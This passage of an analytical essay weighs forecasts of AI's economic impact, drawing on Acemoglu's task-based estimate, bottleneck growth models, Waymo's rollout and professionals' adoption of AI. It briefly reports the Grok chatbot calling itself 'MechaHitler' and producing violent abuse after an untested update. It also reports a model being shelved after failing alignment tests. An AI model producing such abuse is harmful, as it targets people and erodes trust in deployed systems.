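- **One task helps with another.** A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the medical record interprets the scan better.
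- **Blame is hard to divide.** When AI drafts a document and a person signs it, banks, regulators and clients still need someone to hold responsible if it is wrong.

Garicano says he assumes the technology will improve as its builders expect, but two of his three reasons seem to depend on it not improving too far. Handing calls back and forth is expensive only while AI cannot deal with the delicate ones. An AI system that had read the record and questioned the patient might also interpret the scan better, as the radiologist does. Herpfer states this condition explicitly, saying most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI does not become something like artificial general intelligence.

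Responsibility is different because it depends on law and custom rather than ability. Garicano points out that nobody can sue or sack an AI system, and that the registries, licences and courts that hold managers to account took centuries to build. He grants that AI could in principle acquire an equivalent standing. Until then, a human has to sign off on the work, but one accountant could sign off on what ten used to do. The need for a responsible person is therefore much more likely to preserve the job itself than the number of people employed in it.

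### Self-driving cars

A taxi driver's job contains little besides driving, so by this theory it should be easy to automate once a machine drives well enough. Garicano's outline of a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance puts jobs made up of clean, checkable tasks in a separate tier, where AI takes over fast unless regulation, growing demand or a preference for human service protects the worker. Taxi driving comes close to that description, yet removing the driver took more than two decades of development.

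Narayanan and Kapoor explain the delay by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. A better system can drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving it further. But unlike a lost game of chess, a crash can kill someone, so developers can expand the driving only a little at each turn of the loop. They think the same limit applies wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is a poor substitute for reality.

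The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so no law of nature makes learning to drive slow. Current AI needs far more data than a person does, but the project sees no reason why later systems should.

This is a fair answer about learning, but it is less convincing about proving that the cars are safe. (One could object even about learning that the teenager has already spent sixteen years finding out how objects and people move, but a future AI system might also start with a lot of general knowledge.) If a company's cars drive n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that their true rate of fatal crashes is below about 3/n. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so the company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that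 its cars were no worse than human drivers. A system that learned faster would still have to cover those miles, unless regulators agreed to accept some other evidence. Regulators accept much less from a teenager, but a teenager's mistakes affect one car, whereas a fault in a company's software can affect every car it runs.

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, has now driven about that far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so this comparison rests on far more crashes than a comparison of fatal crashes would.

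On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while continuing to carry passengers on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

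Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of defending the status quo for its own sake. The freeway ban does not fit that complaint very well. Several cars made the same mistake, and a good average safety record across all roads does not show that a car can handle a closed freeway. The ban was institutional friction, but a technical failure caused it. Driving supports the normal technology view better than medicine does, since development was slow and the cars still cover a tiny share of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year. It also shows that slow development can eventually produce cars that need no human driver.

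### Legal advice and the lawyers who use AI

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, and a chatbot cannot hold a licence. Kapoor and colleagues also count bans on legal advice from AI among the measures that protect existing arrangements to the public's detriment. The bans restrict who may give advice but do much less to restrict what a licensed lawyer may consult before giving it.

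Lawyers have used that freedom. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The public hears about this use mainly when a lawyer admits to citing a case that a chatbot invented. Such errors have not stopped the profession from using AI, which counts against the idea that people in high-consequence work will wait until a tool is reliable.

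Lawyers have adopted AI extremely quickly, but that does not necessarily make legal services cheaper. Letting lawyers use AI freely while barring outsiders from offering legal services may still slow its effect on the public. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time need not halve the bill if no unlicensed competitor can offer the service. Litigation is also a contest, so if both sides can write twice as much, the judge has twice as much to read.

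### Farrell and Shalizi on bureaucracy

In all these cases, an official decides what the technology may do. Some people expect advanced AI to take over the officials' work too. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues that this expectation misunderstands what bureaucracies are for. People who hold it tend to picture a chain of command in which leaders set goals and the lower ranks fail to carry them out. In that picture, perfectly obedient and tireless AI agents would solve the problem.

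Farrell and Shalizi think disobedience and incompetence are only part of the trouble, because a public agency also has to serve several demands that can't be measured in a common unit. A benefits office, for example, should pay people quickly, refuse fraudulent claims, treat similar cases alike and make allowances for unusual ones. Improving one often makes another worse. No design is best by every standard, so officials "satisfice", political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough. Telling an AI system to weigh the trade-offs carefully doesn't give it an objective scale for doing so.

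AI would also create new problems, because any summary of a complicated reality leaves out information, and what is left out affects who wins and who loses. When nineteenth-century Chicago merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades, trade became easier. But the owners of grain elevators could mix good wheat with poorer wheat until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers who felt cheated had trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by an AI system's decisions to have even more trouble explaining what went wrong, because the system's categories may not match any that people already have words for.

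Farrell and Shalizi's argument does not depend on AI staying weak, which makes it more durable than most of the arguments from cases. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot discover the correct exchange rate between speed and fairness if there isn't one. But human officials cannot discover it either, and they decide anyway. A government could let an AI system make good-enough decisions in their place, and citizens might put up with the results as they put up with the present ones. Farrell and Shalizi therefore give strong reasons to think that AI will not take the politics out of administration, but weaker reasons to think that people will go on doing most of the work.

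### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project holds that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of AI adoption. If so, cases like these come from the wrong places to measure that pace. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in the 2010s needed long meetings, a large budget, technicians to connect it and staff training, none of which ChatGPT required. Even the boldest hospital is fairly careful. The group contrasts hospitals with the company that released an untested update of the chatbot Grok on the social network X in July 2025. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The company briefly withdrew it, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

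There is good evidence that individuals bypass their institutions. Besides the figures for lawyers, the AI Futures Project cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. One of the group's members, a doctor in California, says that he and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. A doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot without asking permission, but he cannot change what public insurance pays for or how his hospital divides work between doctors and nurses. Individual use has brought AI into professional judgement very quickly but left the organisation of the work much as it was.

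Governments are one of the three adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario. In a survey the group cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The group also points to the American tariffs of April 2025, whose rates resembled what four popular AI models recommended when people asked them how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denies having used AI to set the rates. If an official did, a single session with a chatbot affected world trade, and hours of use would be a very poor guide to AI's importance.

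A better-documented case is DOGE, the project led by Elon Musk in 2025 to cut the American federal administration. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell quotes from his essay with Shalizi, which argues that speculation about artificial general intelligence helped to inspire the project. DOGE applied language models and AI agents to many open-ended tasks, "often very badly". Farrell and Shalizi are critics of DOGE, and they say that the cuts had many other causes. Still, the episode is evidence against both camps. A government that did not much mind errors put AI into consequential work within months, which nobody would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of safety limits. But the administration did not run well without the officials, and disruption came faster than the benefits that AI's promoters predict.

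For the armed forces, the AI Futures Project could point mainly to contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. That is about a thousandth of the department's annual budget, and the contracts show only that it intends to use AI, not how much difference AI makes. Armies keep most of the relevant facts secret, so outsiders can't say much for or against this part of the reply.

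AI companies are the strongest case, because they know the technology better than anyone and face few rules about using it on their own work. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one of them. Even these companies sometimes hold back what they have built. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). But a company that delays a release can still use AI in its own research, so such delays do little to slow the loop that matters most to the AI Futures Project, in which AI speeds up AI research.

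Fast adoption inside AI companies does not by itself change a hospital or a court. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help bring about that change. This expectation rests on a forecast of AI's future abilities, since no present case resembles it. The nearest thing to a test is Waymo, which lost access to California's freeways while its crash figures were far better than human drivers'.

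## Economic estimates built up from tasks

Hospitals, taxis and law offices are a small part of the economy, and researchers cannot study every occupation so closely. Some economists therefore estimate how much AI saves on individual tasks and add up the savings. The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in the spring of 2024. He concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years.

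Acemoglu's claim is about the size of AI's effect within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is mainly about speed, so he could be wrong even if they are right.

### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a household spends 2% of its money on bread, and bread becomes 10% cheaper. The household's money now goes about 0.2% further, because 10% of 2% is 0.2%. Hulten showed that the same arithmetic holds for a whole economy, provided that its markets work well. For AI, it gives:

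gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's costs that goes on the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Firms rearrange their work when a task gets cheaper, but for a small change this adds almost nothing to the gain. If firms had already arranged their work about as well as they could, shifting it slightly hardly alters their costs. Economists can therefore ignore most of the detail of how an economy fits together. Under the theorem, anyone who forecasts a 10% gain also has to name tasks and savings that multiply to 10%.

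In practice economists split the two terms into four. *AI Economics* (2026), which compares two such estimates, multiplies the share of tasks AI can do, the share of those tasks where it is worth using, labour's share of costs, and the productivity gain per task.

### How Acemoglu reached 0.66%

Acemoglu took his first input from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 went through the tasks that make up American occupations and judged which ones a language model could greatly speed up. Such tasks, which economists call "exposed", account for 19.9% of the economy.

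A firm will not use AI on every exposed task, because sometimes the system costs more than it saves. To account for this, Acemoglu used a 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images, by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They found that at current costs American firms would save money by using computer vision on only 23% of the tasks it could do. Multiplying 19.9% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

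The saving comes from two studies of workers using AI. Customer-service staff became 14% more productive and professionals doing writing tasks 40%, and the average is 27%. But labour is only part of what a task costs. Acemoglu put its share at 53.5%, so a saving of 27% on labour is a saving of 14.4% on the whole task. The last step is then

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

Spread over ten years, this is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which nobody could pick out in the productivity statistics.

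Many articles give slightly higher numbers because they use the paper's first draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about that draft, quotes 0.71% and 0.55%, where the published paper has 0.66% and 0.53%. The first figure differs because the draft used a labour share of 57% and the published paper used 53.5%. The blog post also warns readers not to mistake 0.71% over a decade for 0.71 percentage points a year, a rate its author would have found plausible.

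The lower figure in each pair allows for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. In the studies that supplied the 27%, it was fairly clear what a good result looked like. Much other work depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success from which a system could learn. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on these tasks, which brings his estimate below 0.53%. If, for example, a quarter of the affected tasks are hard and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the total saving falls by about a fifth, which is roughly the size of his adjustment.

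GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worth investing in more buildings and machines. If capital grows in step with output, the gain in GDP is the gain in TFP divided by labour's share of national income. With a labour share of 60%, a 0.66% gain in TFP becomes a 1.1% gain in GDP. Acemoglu's own range is about 1% to 1.5% over the decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*), and the upper end assumes a bigger rise in investment. The American economy normally grows by that much in six to nine months.

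### The same formula with other inputs

Suppose the share of tasks that language models can speed up stays at 20%, but firms find AI worth using on all of them and it saves 30% of the full cost. The formula then gives 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, nine times Acemoglu's result.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, made substitutions like these using published research. They objected that the 23% comes from computer vision, only one kind of AI, and that holding it constant for ten years assumes AI will not get any cheaper. Svanberg and her colleagues had already calculated how the share would change if costs fell. Aghion and Bunel used an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year. At that rate, about half the exposed tasks would be worth doing with AI after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

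They also raised exposure to 60%, from a study that rated the abilities an occupation calls for instead of its tasks. For the saving they used 40%. They got this by adding a study in which programmers became 55.8% more productive, and by counting the larger gain that customer-service staff reached after a few months. Together with a labour share of 57%, this gives

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years.

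That is 0.68 percentage points a year. Using the lowest and highest inputs they thought defensible, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom.

Some of their changes are better founded than others. The 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and they had to assume that the two were similar. Using it also changes the result most, tripling it on its own. Their objection to the 23% is much harder to answer. With only that correction, Acemoglu's estimate rises to about 1.4%, which is double the original but still small.

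Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute at the AI company Anthropic, considered three possible paths to 2030 without choosing between them. Their full model also covers unemployment and the movement of workers between occupations, but a product of four inputs comes close to its results for TFP. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from Acemoglu's university on which visitors can set the inputs themselves, lists the published values together:

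| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

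(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms. Their 0.30 is a fall of 26% in cost, and 0.80 is a fall of 55%.)

The modest scenario is nearly Acemoglu's forecast compressed into six years. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year in 2030 and almost one in five people in cognitive occupations is out of work. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fitted the substantial scenario.

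The share of tasks matters more in these calculations than the power of the AI, because a saving cannot exceed 100%. If AI did all the labour in Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks for nothing, the formula would give 0.046 × 0.535, or 2.5%. Better AI can take his estimate beyond that only if firms also use it on more tasks. According to *AI Economics*, Acemoglu and Anthropic's researchers roughly agree on the share of tasks that AI can do, at 18 to 20%, but Acemoglu has it speeding up the work by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 and Anthropic by a factor of 9 to 12. The gap sounds enormous. Yet a task done ten times as fast takes 90% less time, and a task done 1.4 times as fast takes 29% less, so the saving is only about three times as large. (Anthropic draws on people's use of its own models, and people tend to bring a model the work it does well.)

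This arithmetic does not specify when the gains will arrive. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate depends on his judgement of what firms will find worth doing within that time. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) combines his framework with an explicit adoption timetable based on how comparable technologies spread in the past. Its result is not independent evidence that AI will spread at the historical pace, because that pace is one of the inputs.

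### The channels that Acemoglu left out

Acemoglu's theory allows AI to raise productivity through four channels:

1. AI takes over tasks that people now do, such as simple translation.
2. AI helps people with tasks they go on doing, for instance by giving them better information or by handling part of the job.
3. AI improves tasks that machines already do, such as automated stock control. Acemoglu calls this the deepening of automation.
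4. AI creates new tasks and products, as computers created programming.

The 0.66% covers only the first two. Acemoglu left out the third because he thought generative AI, which produces text and images, affects quite different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He also left out new tasks, and warned that some could be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. In one illustration, based on research into social media, harmful new tasks add about 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. He excluded a possible effect on the process of science too, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years.

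Critics reply that these omissions determine the result. Leaving out a channel counts its effect as zero, and the missing channels may be the largest. Much of the growth in the second industrial revolution came from improving work that machines already did, with electricity, better machine tools and cheaper steel. The design behind today's language models also helps to steer cars, control robots and detect card fraud, so generative AI is not clearly separate from the older kind of automation. Acemoglu's own earlier work gives new tasks a central role in the growth of wages and productivity, and critics see no good reason to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones.

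The 0.66% figure, then, measures what AI saves on existing human work, not everything AI does to the economy. The abstract nearly states this limit, since it makes the result conditional on AI's effects taking the form of cost savings on tasks. Critics find it harder to supply a replacement estimate, because nobody knows what share of spending will go to products that don't exist yet. Hulten's theorem doesn't help, because a task that nobody does today has a share of zero.

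Acemoglu thinks new tasks are important. He told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that AI that let workers do things they could not do before would be "the real pathway to true human complementarity", but he doubts that the industry is trying to build it. His low estimate is therefore partly a forecast about what companies will choose to develop, and it could be wrong if they choose differently.

### Why the theorem fails for large changes

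Hulten's theorem uses each task's share of spending before the change. These shares barely change when a task becomes slightly cheaper, but they can change a lot when it becomes much cheaper. Whether the cheaper task's share rises or falls depends on how easily firms can use more of it in place of other tasks.

Take a task that accounts for 20% of an economy's costs. If it becomes 5% cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 1%. If it becomes 90% cheaper, the formula gives 18%. Here is the exact gain in TFP under three assumptions about how firms respond:

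| Response of firms | Task 5% cheaper | Task 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| They use all tasks in fixed proportions | 1.0% | 22% |
| They go on spending 20% of their costs on it | 1.0% | 58% |
| They shift strongly towards it | 1.1% | 180% |

(In the last row, when the task's relative price halves, firms use four times as much of it relative to the rest.)

The rows give almost the same answer for the small change, which is why economists like the theorem, but for the large change the highest answer is eight times the lowest. Under fixed proportions the other tasks act as bottlenecks, so even making a task free could not raise productivity by more than 25%. Acemoglu's savings are small enough for the theorem to be a reasonable guide, but it is unreliable for very large savings.

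*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) is an example. In an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8% fall in the time a task took. The paper extends that trend for ten years to get a productivity gain of 175.1%, then calculates 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9%. But the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who is 175.1% more productive needs 64% less time, and using 0.64 instead of 1.751 gives about 7%. For small gains the distinction hardly matters, since 5% more output an hour is nearly the same as 5% less time per task. The calculation also assumes that firms use AI on every exposed task. Using Acemoglu's figure of 23% of those tasks reduces the result to 1.7%. The paper suggests that 19.9% may be too low because better models could open up new kinds of work. That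 could be true, but it would be a reason to change the 0.199.

The theorem is least useful if AI comes to do most of the work in the economy, which is the outcome people most want to know about, because present shares of spending would then be a very poor guide to the result. The formula also leaves out AI that speeds up research. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge this about their own estimate. The gain they calculate ends once the whole economy has adopted AI, while AI that helped produce new ideas could permanently raise the growth rate. They call their figure a possible lower bound for that reason, though they also warn that a few dominant firms could hold back growth by keeping out new competitors.

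### Acemoglu's position in 2026

In reply to most of these objections, Acemoglu says that he was forecasting only ten years ahead and considered only foreseeable technology. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that he still expected a TFP gain of 0.55% and that firms would profitably automate about 5% of tasks. He allowed that AGI could prove him wrong, saying that for really large gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI", but he does not think AGI is near. He thinks current models do badly on too much of what real jobs involve, such as reading a room or connecting ideas from distant fields.

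A month later he repeated the forecast in an essay, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). There he expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work within ten years. The paper's claim is different, because in it AI makes 4.6% of tasks somewhat cheaper and people may go on doing them. If AI replaced all the labour in 5% of the economy at little cost, the formula would give about 2.7%.

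The essay compares AI with speech recognition. In 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking recognised 95% of words correctly, yet consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years. 虎嗅网 lists corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems among the reasons. The example shows that an impressive product can bring consumers little benefit for a long time. But 95% accuracy means that about one word in twenty was wrong, so weak technology probably explains some of the delay.

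Acemoglu nonetheless agreed that "AI is potentially very important and transformative" in a Twitter discussion collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), and argued that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction. He also suggested that AI companies may be producing "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. By this he meant systems with impressive abilities that become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. Joshua Gans, an economist who has written several books on AI, replied that a system could be both distorted and superintelligent.

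The ten-year limit is a good defence against the objection that AI might do everything by 2060, but a weaker one against people who think the foreseeable technology has changed since 2024. A ten-year forecast made in 2026 extends two years further than the original and starts from much stronger models, yet the number is the same.

### The inputs and present AI

The 19.9% rests on judgements from 2023 about which tasks language models could speed up. This leaves out most of a taxi driver's work, although Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver. It also counts AI as saving time on a task, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, which is closer to doing the task than to speeding it up.

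The 27% figure looks outdated for the same reason, since it comes from workers whose assistants drafted or suggested text using models from 2023 or earlier. The 23% figure is perhaps the most outdated. Much of the cost in the computer-vision study came from building and training a system for one particular job, whereas lawyers and doctors started using chatbots without having to build or train anything.

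Use of AI has grown more slowly than its abilities. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity growth still looked small. The share of tasks on which firms use AI well could therefore stay low for some years, even if the share that AI could do keeps rising. Acemoglu may also prove right about hard tasks, for which the studies he used provide no direct evidence.

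Even so, 0.66% now looks too low as a forecast for 2034. Its inputs reflect AI as it was in 2023, and the most plausible corrections to them raise the result, though not without limit. If AI can do 40% of the economy's tasks, firms use it on 60% of those, it saves 70% of the labour, and labour is 55% of the cost, the gain is about 9% over ten years, or a little under one percentage point a year. That would be a remarkable decade for productivity, but far short of explosive growth.

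Some economists who think AI is improving extremely fast still don't expect explosive economic growth. Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and say that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest that 4 to 5% is more reasonable to expect in advanced economies. The American economy normally grows by about 2% a year, so they are predicting a boost roughly twenty times as large as Acemoglu's. They reject the forecasts of 10 to 30% that are common among people who work in AI.

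## Economic models of bottlenecks

Economists who expect rapid AI progress but only moderate growth, such as Moll and Imas, usually point to bottlenecks, the tasks that AI does not speed up. They model how much an economy can produce when AI is extremely good at some tasks and people still do the others.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises fast tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly come to make up more of it. In farming, for example, machines made food cheap, but people wanted only so much of it and spent the savings on other things. Many of these were services such as teaching and nursing, in which an hour's work achieves little more than it used to. Wages in these services must roughly keep up with wages elsewhere to attract workers, so the services become more expensive. Economists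 call this Baumol's cost disease. As the slow-improving industries make up more of the economy, its overall growth slows towards theirs.

Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) applies the idea of bottlenecks to AI, and suggests that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As a caution, it notes that computers now do about a hundred billion times as many calculations per second as they did in the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a similar comparison by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the 2019 chapter. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

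Coey (2025) points out that slow overall growth can hide enormous changes within an economy. Tractors led much of the rural population to leave the countryside, while national growth changed little. The cost disease is therefore a reason to doubt explosive growth, but not a good reason to expect that AI will leave most people's work unchanged.

### A worked example

How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another in production. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms increase their use of a task, relative to other tasks, when its relative price falls by 1%. In the earlier example of a task that becomes 90% cheaper, the fixed proportions correspond to an elasticity of zero and the constant share of spending to an elasticity of 1.

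When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, which produces the cost disease. Every task is then essential, so one weak link can limit the output of the whole economy. The usual illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. If the elasticity were 1 or above, unlimited productivity in a single task would be enough to make total output unlimited. That is implausible for tasks such as ironing or typing, so economists who study bottlenecks choose values below 1.

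The arithmetic is easiest at 0.5. Suppose that AI takes over tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and that people go on doing the rest. Call the output of AI's tasks a and the output of the people's tasks b, and let both start at 1. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = s/a + (1 − s)/b

which makes Y equal to 1 at the start. If AI becomes unlimitedly productive, s/a falls to zero and output rises to 1/(1 − s).

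| Share of costs that goes to AI's tasks | Output, starting from 1 | Yearly growth if this takes 10 years | Yearly growth if this takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 58% | 17% |

Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. Perfect automation of half the economy only doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. The quality of the AI also matters more as the automated share rises. If AI becomes ten times as productive rather than infinitely productive, automating 50% of the economy raises output to 1.8 times its original level, close to the limit of 2. Automating 99% raises it to only about 9 times, compared with a limit of 100.

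The example comes from a more general formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which gives output as

Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks much tighter. At 0.3, automating 90% of the economy raises output to 2.7, and automating 99% raises it to 7.2. They calculate that if AI became unlimitedly productive at everything software now does, about 2% of the American economy, output would rise by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. If it did the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output at 0.3 would rise by less than a fifth. At an elasticity of 0.75, it would more than triple.

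So a great deal depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists know only roughly. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, and Jones and Tonetti cite a study that found 0.4 to 0.5, but these figures are for the elasticity between labour and capital. Firms substitute machines for workers partly by giving whole tasks to machines, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower. This makes 0.3 a reasonable choice, but it doesn't rule out 0.5.

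The formula also leaves out what happens to the workers whose tasks AI takes over. If they all stay idle, output at 90% automation and an elasticity of 0.5 is 10. Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that they all move to the remaining tasks. Ten times as many people then work on each of those tasks, so b rises to 10 and output to 100. To get the full gain, displaced programmers would have to become electricians and nursery teachers as good as the present ones. The real figure should lie between 10 and 100, and closer to 100 the more time people have to retrain.

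### Growth when machines do almost everything

Aghion and colleagues showed that an economy can automate nearly every task without growing explosively. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the share left to people approaches zero but never reaches it. Growth settles at a constant rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of national income. This happens because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend no more of their income on them, while the few remaining human tasks become more and more valuable.

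This would explain how two centuries of automation could have coincided with fairly steady growth. But the result depends on how fast automation proceeds and on whether the machines improve. In another simulation, where machines also get better at the tasks they already do, growth keeps accelerating. The three economists wrote that nobody knew enough to choose between such assumptions.

Jones and Tonetti estimate from American economic history that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. They also estimate that if businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023 would not have happened. Growth therefore depended on continuing to move tasks from people to machines, as well as on improving the machines.

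These figures rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in an industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then used their estimates to simulate the future, with automation speeding up research and research producing better machines. They ran the model at two speeds:

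- **Machines improve as they have in American business generally.** Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration.
- **All machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can do.

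(Infinite income is impossible, of course. It means that growth has accelerated past the point where the equations describe anything real.)

The fast version already fits the facts poorly, since it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate. On the other hand, both versions use past rates of automation, which people who expect explosive growth think AI will exceed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, calls much of the talk sensible but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

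In a journal article that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese, Jones puts the likely future somewhere between explosive growth and Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology. He thinks AI will probably change the economy profoundly over several decades, and that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. Since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic, which first approached him when the article was already in proof.

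### Conditions for explosive growth

Models of explosive growth add a feedback loop in which output pays for more digital workers and research. The loop accelerates if each round is larger than the last and fades if each round is smaller. New ideas become harder to find, which slows the loop.

Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth is that λ/φ + β is greater than 1. To illustrate, suppose society invests enough to have 1% more of everything it can build, including digital workers. If nothing else is scarce, output rises by 1% directly. The extra research adds about 0.32%, for a total gain of 1.32%, and the next round of investment brings a larger gain. If a scarcity of land, energy or some other input cut the direct gain to 0.6%, the total would be only 0.92%, and growth would not be explosive.

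Jones and Tonetti use almost the same number. In their model, 1% more research spending eventually adds a third of 1% to the stock of ideas, an estimate from a study that Jones helped to write. They also have a similar test for an explosion. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, long-run growth in income per person is

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the loop. Φ is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1%. In the slow version of their model Φ is 0.95, and with population growing by 1% a year, growth eventually reaches 19%. The weak links make the approach so gradual that hardly any of this shows up this century. In the fast version Φ is about 2, so growth explodes.

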